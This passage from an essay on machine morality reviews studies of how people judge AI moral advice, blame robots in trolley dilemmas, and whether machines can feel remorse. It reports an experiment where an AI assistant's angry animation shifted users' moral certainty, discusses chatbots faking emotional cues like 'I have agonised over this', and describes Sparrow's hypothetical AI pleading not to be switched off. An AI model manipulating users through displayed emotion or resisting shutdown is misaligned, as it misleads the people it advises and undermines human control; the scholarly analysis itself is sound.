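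Style is a more likely clue. When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Style may also have affected the ratings of quality. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), makes this claim in its title, and Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that style and content are hard to separate. A fluent paragraph may seem wiser than a clumsy one that gives the same reasons.

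The experiment also provides little evidence about dilemmas. Hardly anyone feels torn about whether armed robbery is wrong, and the passages did not have to show a choice between two duties or any regret.

### Comparing a model with an ethicist

Newspaper advice columns provide harder cases. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times as "The Ethicist". *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In another study, people rated a GPT model's explanations slightly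 above those of ordinary participants.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings call for caution because the column's questions are difficult. His concern is reasonable, because when a question has no obvious answer, a layperson's rating of advice as "correct" is evidence that the advice was persuasive but only weak evidence that it was right. GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage, since some of the columns were published before its training data ended.

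Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed both problems. They used twenty dilemmas published after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a style example. Their pilot study included 69 business students, 100 people recruited online, and a group of 17 ethics scholars and clergy. None of the participants knew who or what had written each piece of advice.

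Participants who rated the advice one piece at a time found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Experts preferred it in 55.5% of their choices, but only 11 took part, so experts in general could clearly prefer either one. The pilot suggests that GPT-4 can write advice that many people find as useful as a professional's. But the ratings don't separate good moral judgment from good writing, and matching Appiah's style can't have removed every difference between the texts.

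### Better than a person, or more like one?

People can like a machine's reaction because it differs from an ordinary person's. About two thirds of Aharoni's participants remarked at least once that the computer's passages seemed more rational or less emotional. Participants had also rated those passages as more rational before they knew a computer was involved. If the researchers had trained GPT-4 to write exactly like the students, its answers would have been harder to identify, but participants would presumably have liked them less.

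High ratings are therefore not evidence of predictive fit, and may not be evidence of believability either. Moral emotions and signs of hesitation seem to make a character more believable, while measured, impartial advice suits a newspaper column. A designer who wanted a convincing Agamemnon would have to give up some of the qualities Aharoni's participants admired.

*A moral Turing test* used Greene's dilemmas, which pose harder choices than those in Aharoni's study. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to each dilemma and explained their answers. Another 153 people then guessed who had written each answer, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% when they came from people and the newer one.

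In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, these judges agreed more with the newer model than with people, but they may have preferred its verdicts rather than its reasoning. The agreement score averaged one question about the verdict and one about the justification, and the newer model was less willing than people to endorse harm in these dilemmas. Judges who disapproved of pushing the man would therefore have agreed with the model more often even if they had thought its reasons were poor.

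### Knowing that a machine wrote it

The same judges were less likely to agree with an answer when they believed that a machine had written it, whether or not they were right. *A moral Turing test* describes this as an anti-AI bias, but judges may also have concluded that an answer came from a machine because they found it cold or foolish. To separate these explanations, researchers have to tell people who wrote an answer instead of letting them guess.

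In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, 642 people considered dilemmas from The Ethicist. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27% of the time. The other two groups read advice from Appiah and GPT-4 and said which was more useful. Those who knew the sources picked GPT-4's advice 47% of the time, compared with 54% for those who didn't.

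The last two groups read the same advice and answered the same question, so the 7-point difference between them is good evidence of a modest bias against machines. The increase from 27% to 47% is larger, but the question also changed. Meincke and colleagues attribute the increase to people seeing how good the advice was, though they acknowledge that the new wording may explain part of it. Someone might find ChatGPT's paragraph more useful and still want to talk to a human being about a parent's infidelity.

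Reading the advice didn't always help GPT-4. In four of the twenty dilemmas, people chose it less often afterwards. These dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the others, and Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 was more abstract.

### Blaming machines for what they choose

All these studies asked people about words. In other studies, a machine makes the choice itself, and people judge whether the choice was permissible and how much blame the machine deserves. These judgments bear on credibility because people who blame a machine are treating its behaviour, at least partly, as something it chose. People may also expect a machine to choose differently from a person.

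*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues. People in the study considered it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and far fewer thought the robot had done wrong if it did so. They blamed a human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting. A robot that held back, as a reluctant person might, would therefore avoid little blame.

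In *Should Robots Kill?*, Hristova and Grinberg compared three agents in charge of trolleys at a metal plant. Cyril is a man. Keido is a robot from the year 2050 that looks, thinks and feels like a human but is made of inorganic material. MARK21 is an automated management system. In one version of the story, the agent stops a runaway trolley by releasing the safety belt of a worker hanging above the track, so that his body blocks it. In the other, the agent drops a heavy container on which a worker happens to be standing. In both versions, the agent saves five people and kills one by pressing a button.

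The 159 participants found the sacrifice more permissible for Keido and MARK21 than for Cyril, and they blamed Keido less than either of the others. However, when asked beforehand what the agent should do, 70% wanted Cyril to press the button, 76% wanted Keido to and 80% wanted MARK21 to, differences small enough to be due to chance. Their answers depended more on whether the worker's body was the means of stopping the trolley. Across the three agents, 84% favoured dropping the container and 66% favoured dropping the man.

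Zhang, Wu and colleagues obtained a different result in three experiments with 626 participants. In the first, 195 students read that either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" faced the switch case, and that it either diverted the trolley or did nothing. On scales of 0 to 100, they blamed the program more than the worker (44 against 32) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53 against 62). Whether the agent acted made no clear difference. In the second experiment, 194 students judged the footbridge case. They rated pushing the man as less moral than leaving him alone (38 against 64), with no clear difference between the program and the worker. The third experiment presented both cases to the same participants and produced the same pattern.

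| Study | Machine | Was the sacrifice permissible? | Who received more blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | Robot | More so for the robot | Humans for acting; robots almost equally for acting and refraining |
| Hristova and Grinberg | Humanoid robot and automated system | More so for both machines | The human and the automated system, compared with the humanoid robot |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, switch case | AI program | No clear difference | The program, whether or not it acted |
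| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, footbridge case | AI program | No clear difference | Whoever pushed the man |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory: the thought of pushing someone provokes such a strong emotional reaction that people hardly consider who did it, whereas the switch case leaves them calm enough to ask whether a machine should be making the decision. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure emotion. The footbridge story is also odd when the agent is a program, because a program has no body to push anyone with. Some participants may have imagined a robot, and others may have stopped thinking about the agent.

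### Why the findings conflict

Distinguishing permissibility from blame resolves part of the disagreement. A person can think it permissible for a machine to divert the trolley and still blame it for the death. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' switch case, the students blamed the program more but did not find its behaviour less permissible or more wrong. But Hristova and Grinberg also asked about blame, and their participants blamed the humanoid robot less than the man, so the findings on blame still conflict.

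The studies also described different machines. Keido thinks and feels, whereas the students knew only that the agent was a program. People might blame a machine more if they think it has more of a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants encouraged to see a mind in an AI held it more responsible for a moral violation and the company less responsible. The evidence is weak, since neither difference would have been statistically significant in an ordinary two-tailed test. The metal plant result also contradicts the idea, since participants blamed the robot with human feelings less than the system without them.

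People who blame a machine may sometimes be thinking of its makers. If a questionnaire asks only about the program, a participant who thinks that nobody should have put a program in charge of a railway can express that opinion only by blaming the program. This could explain why the students blamed the program even when it did nothing. It would also fit the result for MARK21, a name that sounds more like an installed product than Keido does. Researchers could test the explanation by letting participants divide the blame between the machine, the company and the engineers.

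People's opinion of a machine also depends on the job they think it is doing. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from upholding a rule that others have already settled, such as checking whether a clothing company's suppliers use forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans for upholding rules, apparently because they did not suspect it of ulterior motives. People may therefore trust a railway program that diverts the trolley more than they would trust a nervous railway worker if they think it is applying an agreed safety rule, but be appalled if they think it is deciding who should die.

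People may therefore not find a machine equally acceptable even if it reacts just as a person would. Malle's results suggest that people would more readily excuse a signalman who could not bring himself to pull the lever than a robot that also failed to pull it. If the robot then said it had felt torn, they might find the explanation out of place.

### What displayed anger does to observers

A machine can display emotion without having any, and the display can influence people facing a dilemma. In *Anger Speaks Louder?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge acts such as paying a ransom to guerrillas, which would save a hostage but fund more violence. Participants made a decision and rated their certainty. An AI assistant then argued against the decision in about thirty words written by GPT-4o, and participants decided again. One group saw the assistant's words in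 an animated speech bubble designed to express anger, another saw a bubble designed to express sadness, and a third saw no animation. The wording was unemotional in all three conditions.

The researchers measured how far each participant's certainty moved away from the first decision:

Reversal shift = (−1)ⁿ × (second rating − first rating)

Ratings run from −3 (certain that the act is acceptable) to 3 (certain that it is not). *n* is 0 for participants who first called the act acceptable and 1 for those who did not. Moving from −3 to −1 gives a shift of 2, as does moving from 3 to 1. A negative shift means the participant became more certain.

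The average shift was 0.81 with the angry bubble, 0.45 with the sad one and 0.34 with no animation. The shift with the angry bubble was significantly larger than the other two, but less than half a point larger than with no animation. In each scenario, between 9% and 18% of participants changed their original decision.

It is less clear that anger caused the effect. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who saw the angry bubble rated the anger the assistant expressed at an average of only 0.34, and the sadness at 1.05. They may have responded to the bubble's movement, or to a general impression that the assistant was upset. The study did not include a moving bubble that expressed no emotion, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

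Whatever caused it, the extra doubt did not come from a better argument. A friend's anger can be a reason to think again, because she may have noticed a wrong you missed. The assistant's anger was not evidence of a wrong, because the researchers had programmed it to oppose every participant's choice. They think lower certainty could be useful, since it can make people more open-minded. It could have that effect on someone who had dismissed the hostage without much thought, but the same bubble would also unsettle someone who had thought carefully and chosen well.

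Participants did not find the angry assistant more sympathetic or trustworthy than the others, so an emotional display may influence people without increasing their trust. Participants were also poor judges of its influence. Men said the assistant affected their moral thinking more when it was angry than when it was sad. Women reported more influence from the sad assistant than from the one with no animation. Yet according to *Anger Speaks Louder?*, anger had the larger effect on certainty in both men and women.

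### Unwarranted trust

The risk is greater when people trust an adviser whose advice is unreliable. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how they phrased the question. Wording can still affect newer models' answers. The researchers then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers before asking for a judgment on the switch or the footbridge case.

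In both cases, participants were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. Telling them that the argument came from a chatbot rather than a moral adviser made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But when they reported what they would have thought on their own, their answers still followed the advice. They thought others were more influenced, and expected only 67% of the other participants to have made the same judgment without the advice.

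Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who later remembered both what the advice was and who had given it. People who skimmed the advice were probably less affected by it and more likely to be excluded, so the effect on ordinary readers may be smaller than the study found. The result is still worrying, because even participants who had paid attention did not notice that the advice had influenced them.

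Conversation with a machine does not always change people's verdicts. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 students discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three. In some groups, one member was secretly GPT-5, acting as either a supportive or a contrarian teammate. Students with the supportive teammate more often gave reasons for their claims and stated the limits of those claims. But students' final decisions depended mainly on their initial opinions. Krügel's participants had read the advice before giving any opinion, which may have made them easier to sway.

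A chatbot's convincing manner could mislead people. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* argues that emotional expressions, personal opinions and displays of confidence lead people to see a model as more human, especially when it gives moral advice. Models can easily produce these cues, which do not make the advice more reliable. A chatbot could write "I have agonised over this" before recommending either for or against sacrificing one person to save others.

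Labelling the source seems to do little to protect people from being swayed, since it reduced the preference for GPT-4's advice by only 7 points in Meincke's experiment and had almost no effect in Krügel's. Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask a chatbot for the opposing arguments. People could also ask it the same question in different words. In December 2022 that might have shown them that ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent, but each participant in Krügel's experiment saw only one answer.

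## Does a sincere reaction require feeling or having something to lose?

A chatbot can write that it agonised over a decision even if it didn't, and people's ratings of its advice can't show whether it did. Suppose a program that controls railway switches faces the switch case and diverts the trolley, killing the man on the side track. His widow asks for an explanation, and the program replies, "I am sorry, I had no better option." Whether the reply is sincere depends on what each half expresses.

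"I had no better option" expresses a belief. Engineers could check whether it is true by examining the tracks and signals, but it is sincere only if the program believes it. "I am sorry" is more ambiguous. A stranger at the funeral could say it and mean only that the death is sad. Whoever diverted the trolley would normally say it to express regret at having caused the death, or remorse for having acted wrongly. Remorse is hard to combine with "I had no better option", because someone who had no better option acted wrongly only if every option was wrong, as in a genuine dilemma.

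### The Turing Triage Test

If the program has no inner life, it feels neither regret nor remorse. In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that we cannot seriously believe that machines have an inner life. He imagines a hospital that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) to diagnose patients. The AI converses so well that people on the telephone cannot tell it from a human. A fire cuts off most of the hospital's power, and the senior medical officer has to choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later the AI's battery begins to fail. It draws on the remaining power, which endangers the surviving patient, and pleads with the officer to let it keep existing. Switching it off would fuse its circuits and destroy it permanently, and nobody else's life depends on the choice.

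A machine passes the test if the second choice is about as hard as the first, so that an officer could sometimes reasonably save the machine and let the patient die. Sparrow thinks that machines fail:

1. A choice between two lives is a dilemma only if remorse would make sense whichever one the officer ended.
2. Remorse, like grief and sympathy, is a response to a particular individual with an inner life.
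3. We cannot seriously believe that a machine has an inner life.
4. So remorse for switching off the AI would not make sense, and the second choice is not a dilemma.

Sparrow supports the third premise with a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in lights. An engineer tells us which pattern of flashing means it is in pain and which means it is happy, and we try to spare it pain. Then she admits that she was reading the wrong manual. He thinks that nothing could then settle what the machine feels, or whether it feels anything. We don't have this problem with people, because when a woman burns her hand, we see that she is in pain. Sparrow thinks even a robot with a human face would fail the test, because we would know that somebody had designed it and the doubt would return.

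Doubt does not seem enough to support this conclusion. If a demolition crew blew up a building without knowing whether anyone was inside, they would have good reason to be troubled, even if they never found out. An officer who destroyed a pleading machine without knowing whether it could suffer might be in the same position.

Sparrow also uses the test against the view that a person is any being with certain mental capacities, such as reasoning, self-awareness and long-term projects. Future machines might have more of these than any human being, so on that view the officer would eventually be obliged to save the machine every time. He concludes that the view is wrong. But someone who holds it doesn't have to rank people by how much of each capacity they have. Hospitals don't decide which patient to save by intelligence, and the officer could likewise treat all beings above a certain level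 as equals.

The test is about whether a human could wrong a machine, but the widow wants to know whether a machine is sorry for what it did to her husband. Only the premise about an inner life connects the two questions.

### Functional guilt

Functionalists can answer the filing cabinet example. They hold that a state is pain because of its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. Damage brings it on, and it makes a creature cry out, protect the injured part and want the pain to stop. Sparrow's cabinet is supposed to have states that play the same role as our pain. If it does, an engineer wouldn't have to rely on the manual. She could hold a flame to the cabinet, see which lights came on, and check whether the machine then tried to avoid flames. If the lights came on and nothing else happened, they would not be playing the role of pain. But this test can't show that the state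 feels like anything, and many people think the feeling is what makes it pain.

The philosophers Björnsson and Hess take a similar approach to guilt in corporations. Semler (2025) lists their conditions in *On Artificial Moral Agency*. The corporation must believe that it is responsible, and direct its attention and something like anger at its own failures. It must also be disposed to submit to others, provide compensation, do penance, and change both the behaviour and whatever caused it. Björnsson and Hess think that a corporation can meet all these conditions, although it has no consciousness of its own.

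This is a demanding standard for the railway program. The program would not meet it if its designers had just added an instruction to display "I am sorry" after every fatal accident. Arkin's robot, which gives up a weapon after unexpected damage, would meet at most one or two of the conditions.

Semler accepts that an artificial agent could have guilt in this functional sense, but thinks people sometimes want more. Her example is a company that spills oil into the ocean because of how it is organised, with no single person to blame. The company can pay compensation and review its safety procedures, but we also want someone to feel bad about what happened. An artificial agent could have a form of regret without feeling, such as a desire that things had gone differently, but in her view it could not genuinely express a feeling it lacked.

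That seems right about "I feel terrible", but less clearly right about "I am sorry", because people can be sorry for something for years, including while they are asleep or absorbed in a film. If the widow had forgiven a signalman, she would be unlikely to withdraw her forgiveness on learning that he was too tired to feel anything when he wrote to her, but she might well do so if she learned that he had never felt anything about the death.

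### Judging by appearances

Mark Coeckelbergh argues that we already judge other people's moral emotions by how they appear, so we should be prepared to judge machines the same way. On his view, if the widow would have accepted the same words and later conduct from a signalman, she would be applying a double standard by rejecting them from the program.

Semler replies that appearances are good evidence of remorse in people because we already know that human beings are conscious and can feel it, so we have to ask only whether a particular person feels it now. With a machine, we can't take that capacity for granted. She also describes a couple, Bert and Ernie, in which Bert behaves lovingly but feels nothing for Ernie. Ernie would think differently of the relationship if he found out, even if Bert's behaviour had been perfect. So people care about more than appearances even when no machine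 is involved.

The double-standard charge is weakest when the program is a language model. Such a model learns from text in which people apologise after accidents, so it would probably produce "I am sorry" whether or not it had any state resembling regret. The widow would have better evidence if the program also changed how it ran the railway and nobody had trained it to do so.

### Does understanding harm require feeling it?

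Carissa Véliz compares algorithms to "moral zombies", imaginary agents who behave exactly as moral agents do but feel nothing. A moral zombie might save a life or take one, but would neither celebrate the first nor regret the second. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous and morally responsible.
2. Both require a moral understanding that comes only from experiencing pleasure and pain.
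3. Algorithms cannot experience pleasure or pain.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

On this view, the railway program can record that a man died but cannot understand why his death was bad, so it is in no position to answer for it or apologise.

Semler, whose thesis Véliz supervised, rejects the second premise. People can know what grief is without having lost anyone, and can understand why being a refugee matters morally without having been one. Semler thinks understanding a moral claim means grasping how it depends on the reasons for it. A teacher can check whether a student understands a topic by asking her to explain it and apply it to new cases, without finding out what she feels. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide, since students often have it when they are wrong.

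These examples show that someone can understand a harm without having suffered that particular harm, but not that someone could understand it without having suffered at all. A person who has never grieved has still been hurt, lonely or afraid. Semler replies that ordinary experience gives us only limited understanding, since someone who has only been sad does not understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent being told otherwise. But sadness could be necessary for understanding depression even if it isn't sufficient, so this reply doesn't refute Véliz's premise, though Véliz still has to show that it is true.

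The program needs much less to understand the second half of its reply. It has to know what its alternatives were and why each was worse. An engineer could test this by asking the program what it would have done if a third track had been empty or the man had had time to step aside. If it still answered that it had no better option, it would not understand what it was claiming.

### Acting for the right reasons

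An agent can understand a reason without acting on it. A signalman might know that diverting the trolley would save five people, but divert it because he hated the man on the side track. If he told the man's widow that he was sorry, he would be lying. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot act for the right reasons, and Semler counts them among those who think that moral judgment requires conscious experience. On their view, the program might divert the trolley whenever it should without ever doing so in order to save anyone.

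Semler answers that people often decide what is right without feeling drawn to it, or when their feelings pull them equally in both directions. If we learned that a woman's feelings had played no part in a series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had ignored the reasons. This seems a good reply, but Semler also argues that the AI systems existing when she wrote had no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so did not act in the relevant sense. If such a system said "I had no better option", the statement could be true without being sincere, because the system would have no belief to express.

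Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement*, describes what acting on a moral reason might involve, and deliberately leaves open whether the agent is conscious. His example is MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a slightly drunk colleague, is blocking a doorway, and the robot has a built-in taser. It holds three beliefs, each of the later ones about the one before:

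1. Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
2. Tasering him for that purpose would be wrong.
3. It is right to accept this judgment as a guide to action.

Podschwadek calls the third belief normative endorsement. A robot that left Frank alone only to avoid sanctions would behave correctly but deserve no praise. Similarly, the railway program might apologise because it accepts that anyone who causes a death owes the family an account of it, or only because an apology makes a lawsuit less likely.

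Designers could install the third belief along with the other two. Podschwadek therefore requires that the agent be able to examine its moral beliefs and reject them. He accepts that people mostly follow moral rules out of habit, but thinks it is enough that they could question them. He also points out that moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict, so an agent that examined them might find good reasons to stop following them, which designers may not welcome. A dilemma could easily lead to this. After the accident, the railway program might decide that the rule against killing was useless as a guide, and no longer be sorry. If its designers made that impossible, its apologies would be more dependable, but by Podschwadek's standard it would deserve no credit for them.

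Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, requires less, because he is writing about cooperation rather than praise. He thinks artificial agents could live by shared norms without emotions like ours if they could regulate their own behaviour, represent other people's goals and information, and make commitments. Governments, universities and unions already do these things without a unified consciousness. A system could also model what somebody feels, and give that person's goals weight for their own sake, without reliving the experience. Railton accepts that guilt, loyalty and forgiveness greatly help people live together, but he doesn't think norms depend on them.

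If he is right, the program could promise the widow that trains will slow down wherever people are working on the track, and she could rely on that promise without believing that the program was sorry. People rely on insurance contracts without supposing that the insurer would feel bad about breaking them.

### Having something to lose

In a later paper, *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that remorse requires a certain kind of life. He describes Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that gives the advice a panel of ethicists would give, follows it, and sleeps well. Sparrow finds this shallow, although nobody would object if Adam had used an app to work out a mortgage. Anyone can do a calculation for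 Adam, but the decision about his father remains his, and any remorse he later feels will be for what he did, not for what the app recommended.

The argument about machines can be set out like this:

1. A moral dilemma is a dilemma for a particular agent, who must be capable of remorse over the decision.
2. An agent is capable of remorse only if we can make sense of the idea that guilt might blight its life or forgiveness transform it.
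3. We cannot make sense of this idea for a machine, which lacks the sort of life and the expressive face and body that would let us tell real remorse from false.
4. So a machine cannot face a moral dilemma.

On this view, the designers or the railway company, not the program, faced the choice between one man and five, and they owe the widow the apology. Sparrow thinks that a speaker's life also affects the weight of the words, so the same remark can be profound from an admirable person and banal on a tea towel. The widow might find some comfort if a retired signalman who had once killed a man in the same way told her that there had been no better option, but the same sentence from the program would carry no more weight than if she had read it in a leaflet.

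The second premise is plausible, because it is hard to call something remorse if it makes no difference to the one who has it. The third is more doubtful. Imagine that a stroke leaves the signalman able to move only his eyes, and he spells out his apology to the widow one letter at a time. She could reasonably believe him without any expression or tone of voice to go by. Sparrow might answer that she knows what kind of creature the signalman is. The argument would then depend on machines being unlike us, and that may change. *Can machines be people*, his 2011 follow-up to the Triage Test, suggests that machines would have to become much more like human beings before they could be persons. In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, a reply to Sparrow, Gogoshin (2023) is cautiously optimistic that such machines are possible.

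The agents that Balkenius and colleagues propose would draw on signals from their own bodies, so they might have something to lose. A robot that had to keep itself charged and undamaged could fare well or badly. But having something to lose is not enough for remorse. A thief who is terrified of prison has a lot to lose and may not be sorry at all. The robot would also have to be affected by what happened to the worker. The social emotions that Balkenius and colleagues want their agents to develop might make this possible.

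The railway program has much less to lose. Its engineers could restore a copy saved the day before the accident, and the restored program would have no record of the man. If identical copies ran ten other railways, it would be unclear whether they should be sorry too.

Semler thinks an agent could be responsible for a death without having anything to lose. She assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged, so an unconscious artificial agent could wrong us, but we would not wrong it even by destroying or reprogramming it for something it had not done. Such an agent would fail the Triage Test, because the officer could switch it off without wronging it, but it could still owe the widow an apology. According to Semler, it could not make itself vulnerable to her in the way Vallor and Vierkant describe. If the widow told a signalman what her life had been like since the accident, it would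 hurt him to listen. The program could take in the same facts and give them weight in later decisions without being hurt.

### What the apology commits the program to

The meaning of "I am sorry" determines what the program must feel, understand and do. The table gives three possible meanings, from least to most demanding.

| Meaning | What it must feel | What it must understand | What it must be able to do next |
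|---|---|---|---|
| "I caused his death, and I owe you an explanation and help." | Nothing | What its alternatives were, and what the widow has lost | Answer her questions, help to make amends and make another accident less likely |
| "I regret that he died." | Nothing, according to functionalists; sorrow, according to their critics | The same, and why his death was bad | The same, and take a way of saving everyone if one appears |
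| "I feel remorse for killing him." | Guilt that could affect the rest of its existence | The same, and that it acted wrongly | The same, and accept blame and forgiveness |

A program could probably satisfy the first row without consciousness if it has beliefs and Véliz is wrong about understanding. It would also need a memory and some control over the railway. A chatbot that deleted the conversation afterwards could not keep a promise to the widow, however well it explained itself. Amends are a further problem because the compensation would come from the company's money. When a signalman gives up his savings or weekends to help the family, the sacrifice is part of his apology. A program with no money and no other use for its time cannot make such a sacrifice.

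Some victims will not mind if the agent apologising to them cannot feel guilt. Semler compares a mechanic who unfairly moves a customer to the back of the queue with a military commander who sends a soldier into danger. The customer may be entitled to compensation but hardly needs the mechanic to feel guilty. The soldier, however, has reason to want a commander who feels the weight of the decision and has to live with it. Killing a man on a side track seems closer to the commander's case, so the man's widow could reasonably want an apology from someone who can feel the loss.

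The railway could give her both an explanation and an apology. The program could tell her exactly what it did and what the alternatives were, and leave the apology to the person who put it in charge of the switches.

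## Which moral intuitions resist encoding, and which should be copied?

The designer of a program that controls railway switches has to decide what the program will base its choices on. Copying people's moral intuitions is an obvious approach, since the program will be acting among people. But some intuitions may be impossible to write down, and people may not act on the ones they report. Even after copying an intuition, the designer needs a reason to think the program should follow it.

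### Reasons that change sides

If a remark would be funny, that is usually a reason to make it at a dinner party, but it may be a reason not to make it at a funeral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses funny remarks to illustrate holism about reasons, the view that any consideration that is a reason in one case could count for nothing in another, or count the other way. Moral particularists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, often use holism to argue that morality is not best understood in terms of principles.

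A reason that changes in this way differs from one that is outweighed. When Ross's promise-breaker stops to help someone, there is still a reason to keep the promise, but the other person's need is a stronger reason to help. But suppose you borrow a book and then learn that the lender stole it from a library. Dancy thinks having borrowed it from him no longer gives you any reason to return it to him.

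The weighted sums fitted to the Moral Machine data mostly give each feature a fixed weight, so they cannot represent a feature that makes an act better in one situation and worse in another. A modeller can repair a known exception by adding a weight for a combination of features. If funniness has a weight of 0.5, and being funny at a funeral has an additional weight of −0.9, a joke scores 0.5 at dinner and −0.4 at a funeral. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and 14 features have 16,383. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote a list of moral rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.

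Holism alone doesn't prove this, because a principle can include its own exceptions, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it". Holism implies that reasons can change from case to case, but not that the list of conditions for those changes is endless. Whether a programmer could write down our intuitions therefore depends on the length of the list, which philosophical argument doesn't seem able to settle.

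### Learning verdicts without rules

Critics asked Dancy how anyone could learn right from wrong if there were no principles to learn. He suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might provide the answer, since they learn from examples and can then classify new cases. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) examined this suggestion with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier.

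In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add motives and consequences from a list of 14. The network processes one phrase at a time, using 24 internal units to combine it with a record of the earlier phrases. It should output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. For example, the target is −1 for killing to make money and 1 for killing in self-defence and to defend the innocent, with many lives saved. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He gave it no moral rules. Training only adjusted the connections between units to bring the outputs closer to the verdicts he supplied.

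He then studied what the network had learned, using cases modelled on a famous argument about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a sick violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape a burden of this kind, but not killing someone to escape it. He also tested simpler cases:

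- For "Jill kills Jack", the output was "impermissible".
- When he replaced the verb with a meaningless blank and added that Jill was freed from an imposed burden, the output was "permissible".

Guarini concludes that in this network killing counts against an act, freedom from a burden counts for it, and killing outweighs freedom when both occur. He calls these contributory standards. In his version, a feature always counts in the same direction, though its strength can vary. The network therefore seems to have learned something closer to Ross's duties than to Dancy's morality without principles.

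The network's internal representation of a case contains more information than its verdict. The values of the 24 units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, so Guarini could measure its distance from the centre of the permissible cases and from the centre of the impermissible ones. He used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each group is. If the cases in a group typically vary by 4 in one direction and by 1 in another, a gap of 4 counts as 1 in the first direction and as 4 in the second. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but by this measure it lay closer to the permissible cases. Guarini compares this to someone who condemns abortion after rape but is troubled by its similarity to unplugging the violinist.

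The experiment is not a strong test of particularism. Guarini chose the verdicts and described the cases in phrases such as "out of revenge", which already pick out what matters morally. If his own verdicts followed contributory standards, a network that learned them would appear to follow the same standards. A particularist can reply that real situations are less orderly. Guarini argues in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that Dancy's view also has trouble explaining why similarity between cases comes in degrees, but that argument does not depend on the network.

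The network does help answer the claim that a machine can learn only what someone can write down. Guarini calls a list of conditions surveyable if it is short enough for a person to use in practical reasoning. A network could in principle learn a list far too long for that. For instance, planning a killing in advance usually makes it worse, but Guarini suggests that careful planning in a just war may make killing less bad by keeping it within limits. A network with enough examples might learn many such exceptions without anyone stating them, and language models have learned from vastly more examples than this network did.

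The most radical form of particularism would be a problem for networks too. If there were no pattern in how reasons combine, old cases would not help with a new one. But then people couldn't learn from experience either, and they can. So the intuitions that resist explicit rules probably don't resist encoding altogether. But when a network learns them from examples, designers have no list of exceptions to check. Guarini says the Moral Case Classifier cannot give reasons for its verdicts to itself or anyone else.

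### What people say and what they do

A network that learns from examples also learns their flaws. Most examples used to train models of moral judgment are answers to imaginary dilemmas, which may be a poor guide to what people would do in real ones.

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared how people act when facing a dilemma with how people say they would act. Each participant in one group stood in front of two cages, one containing five mice and the other a single mouse. A machine was apparently about to give the five a painful electric shock, and participants could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that. In this group, 84% pressed the button. In another group, who only read about the situation, 66% said they would.

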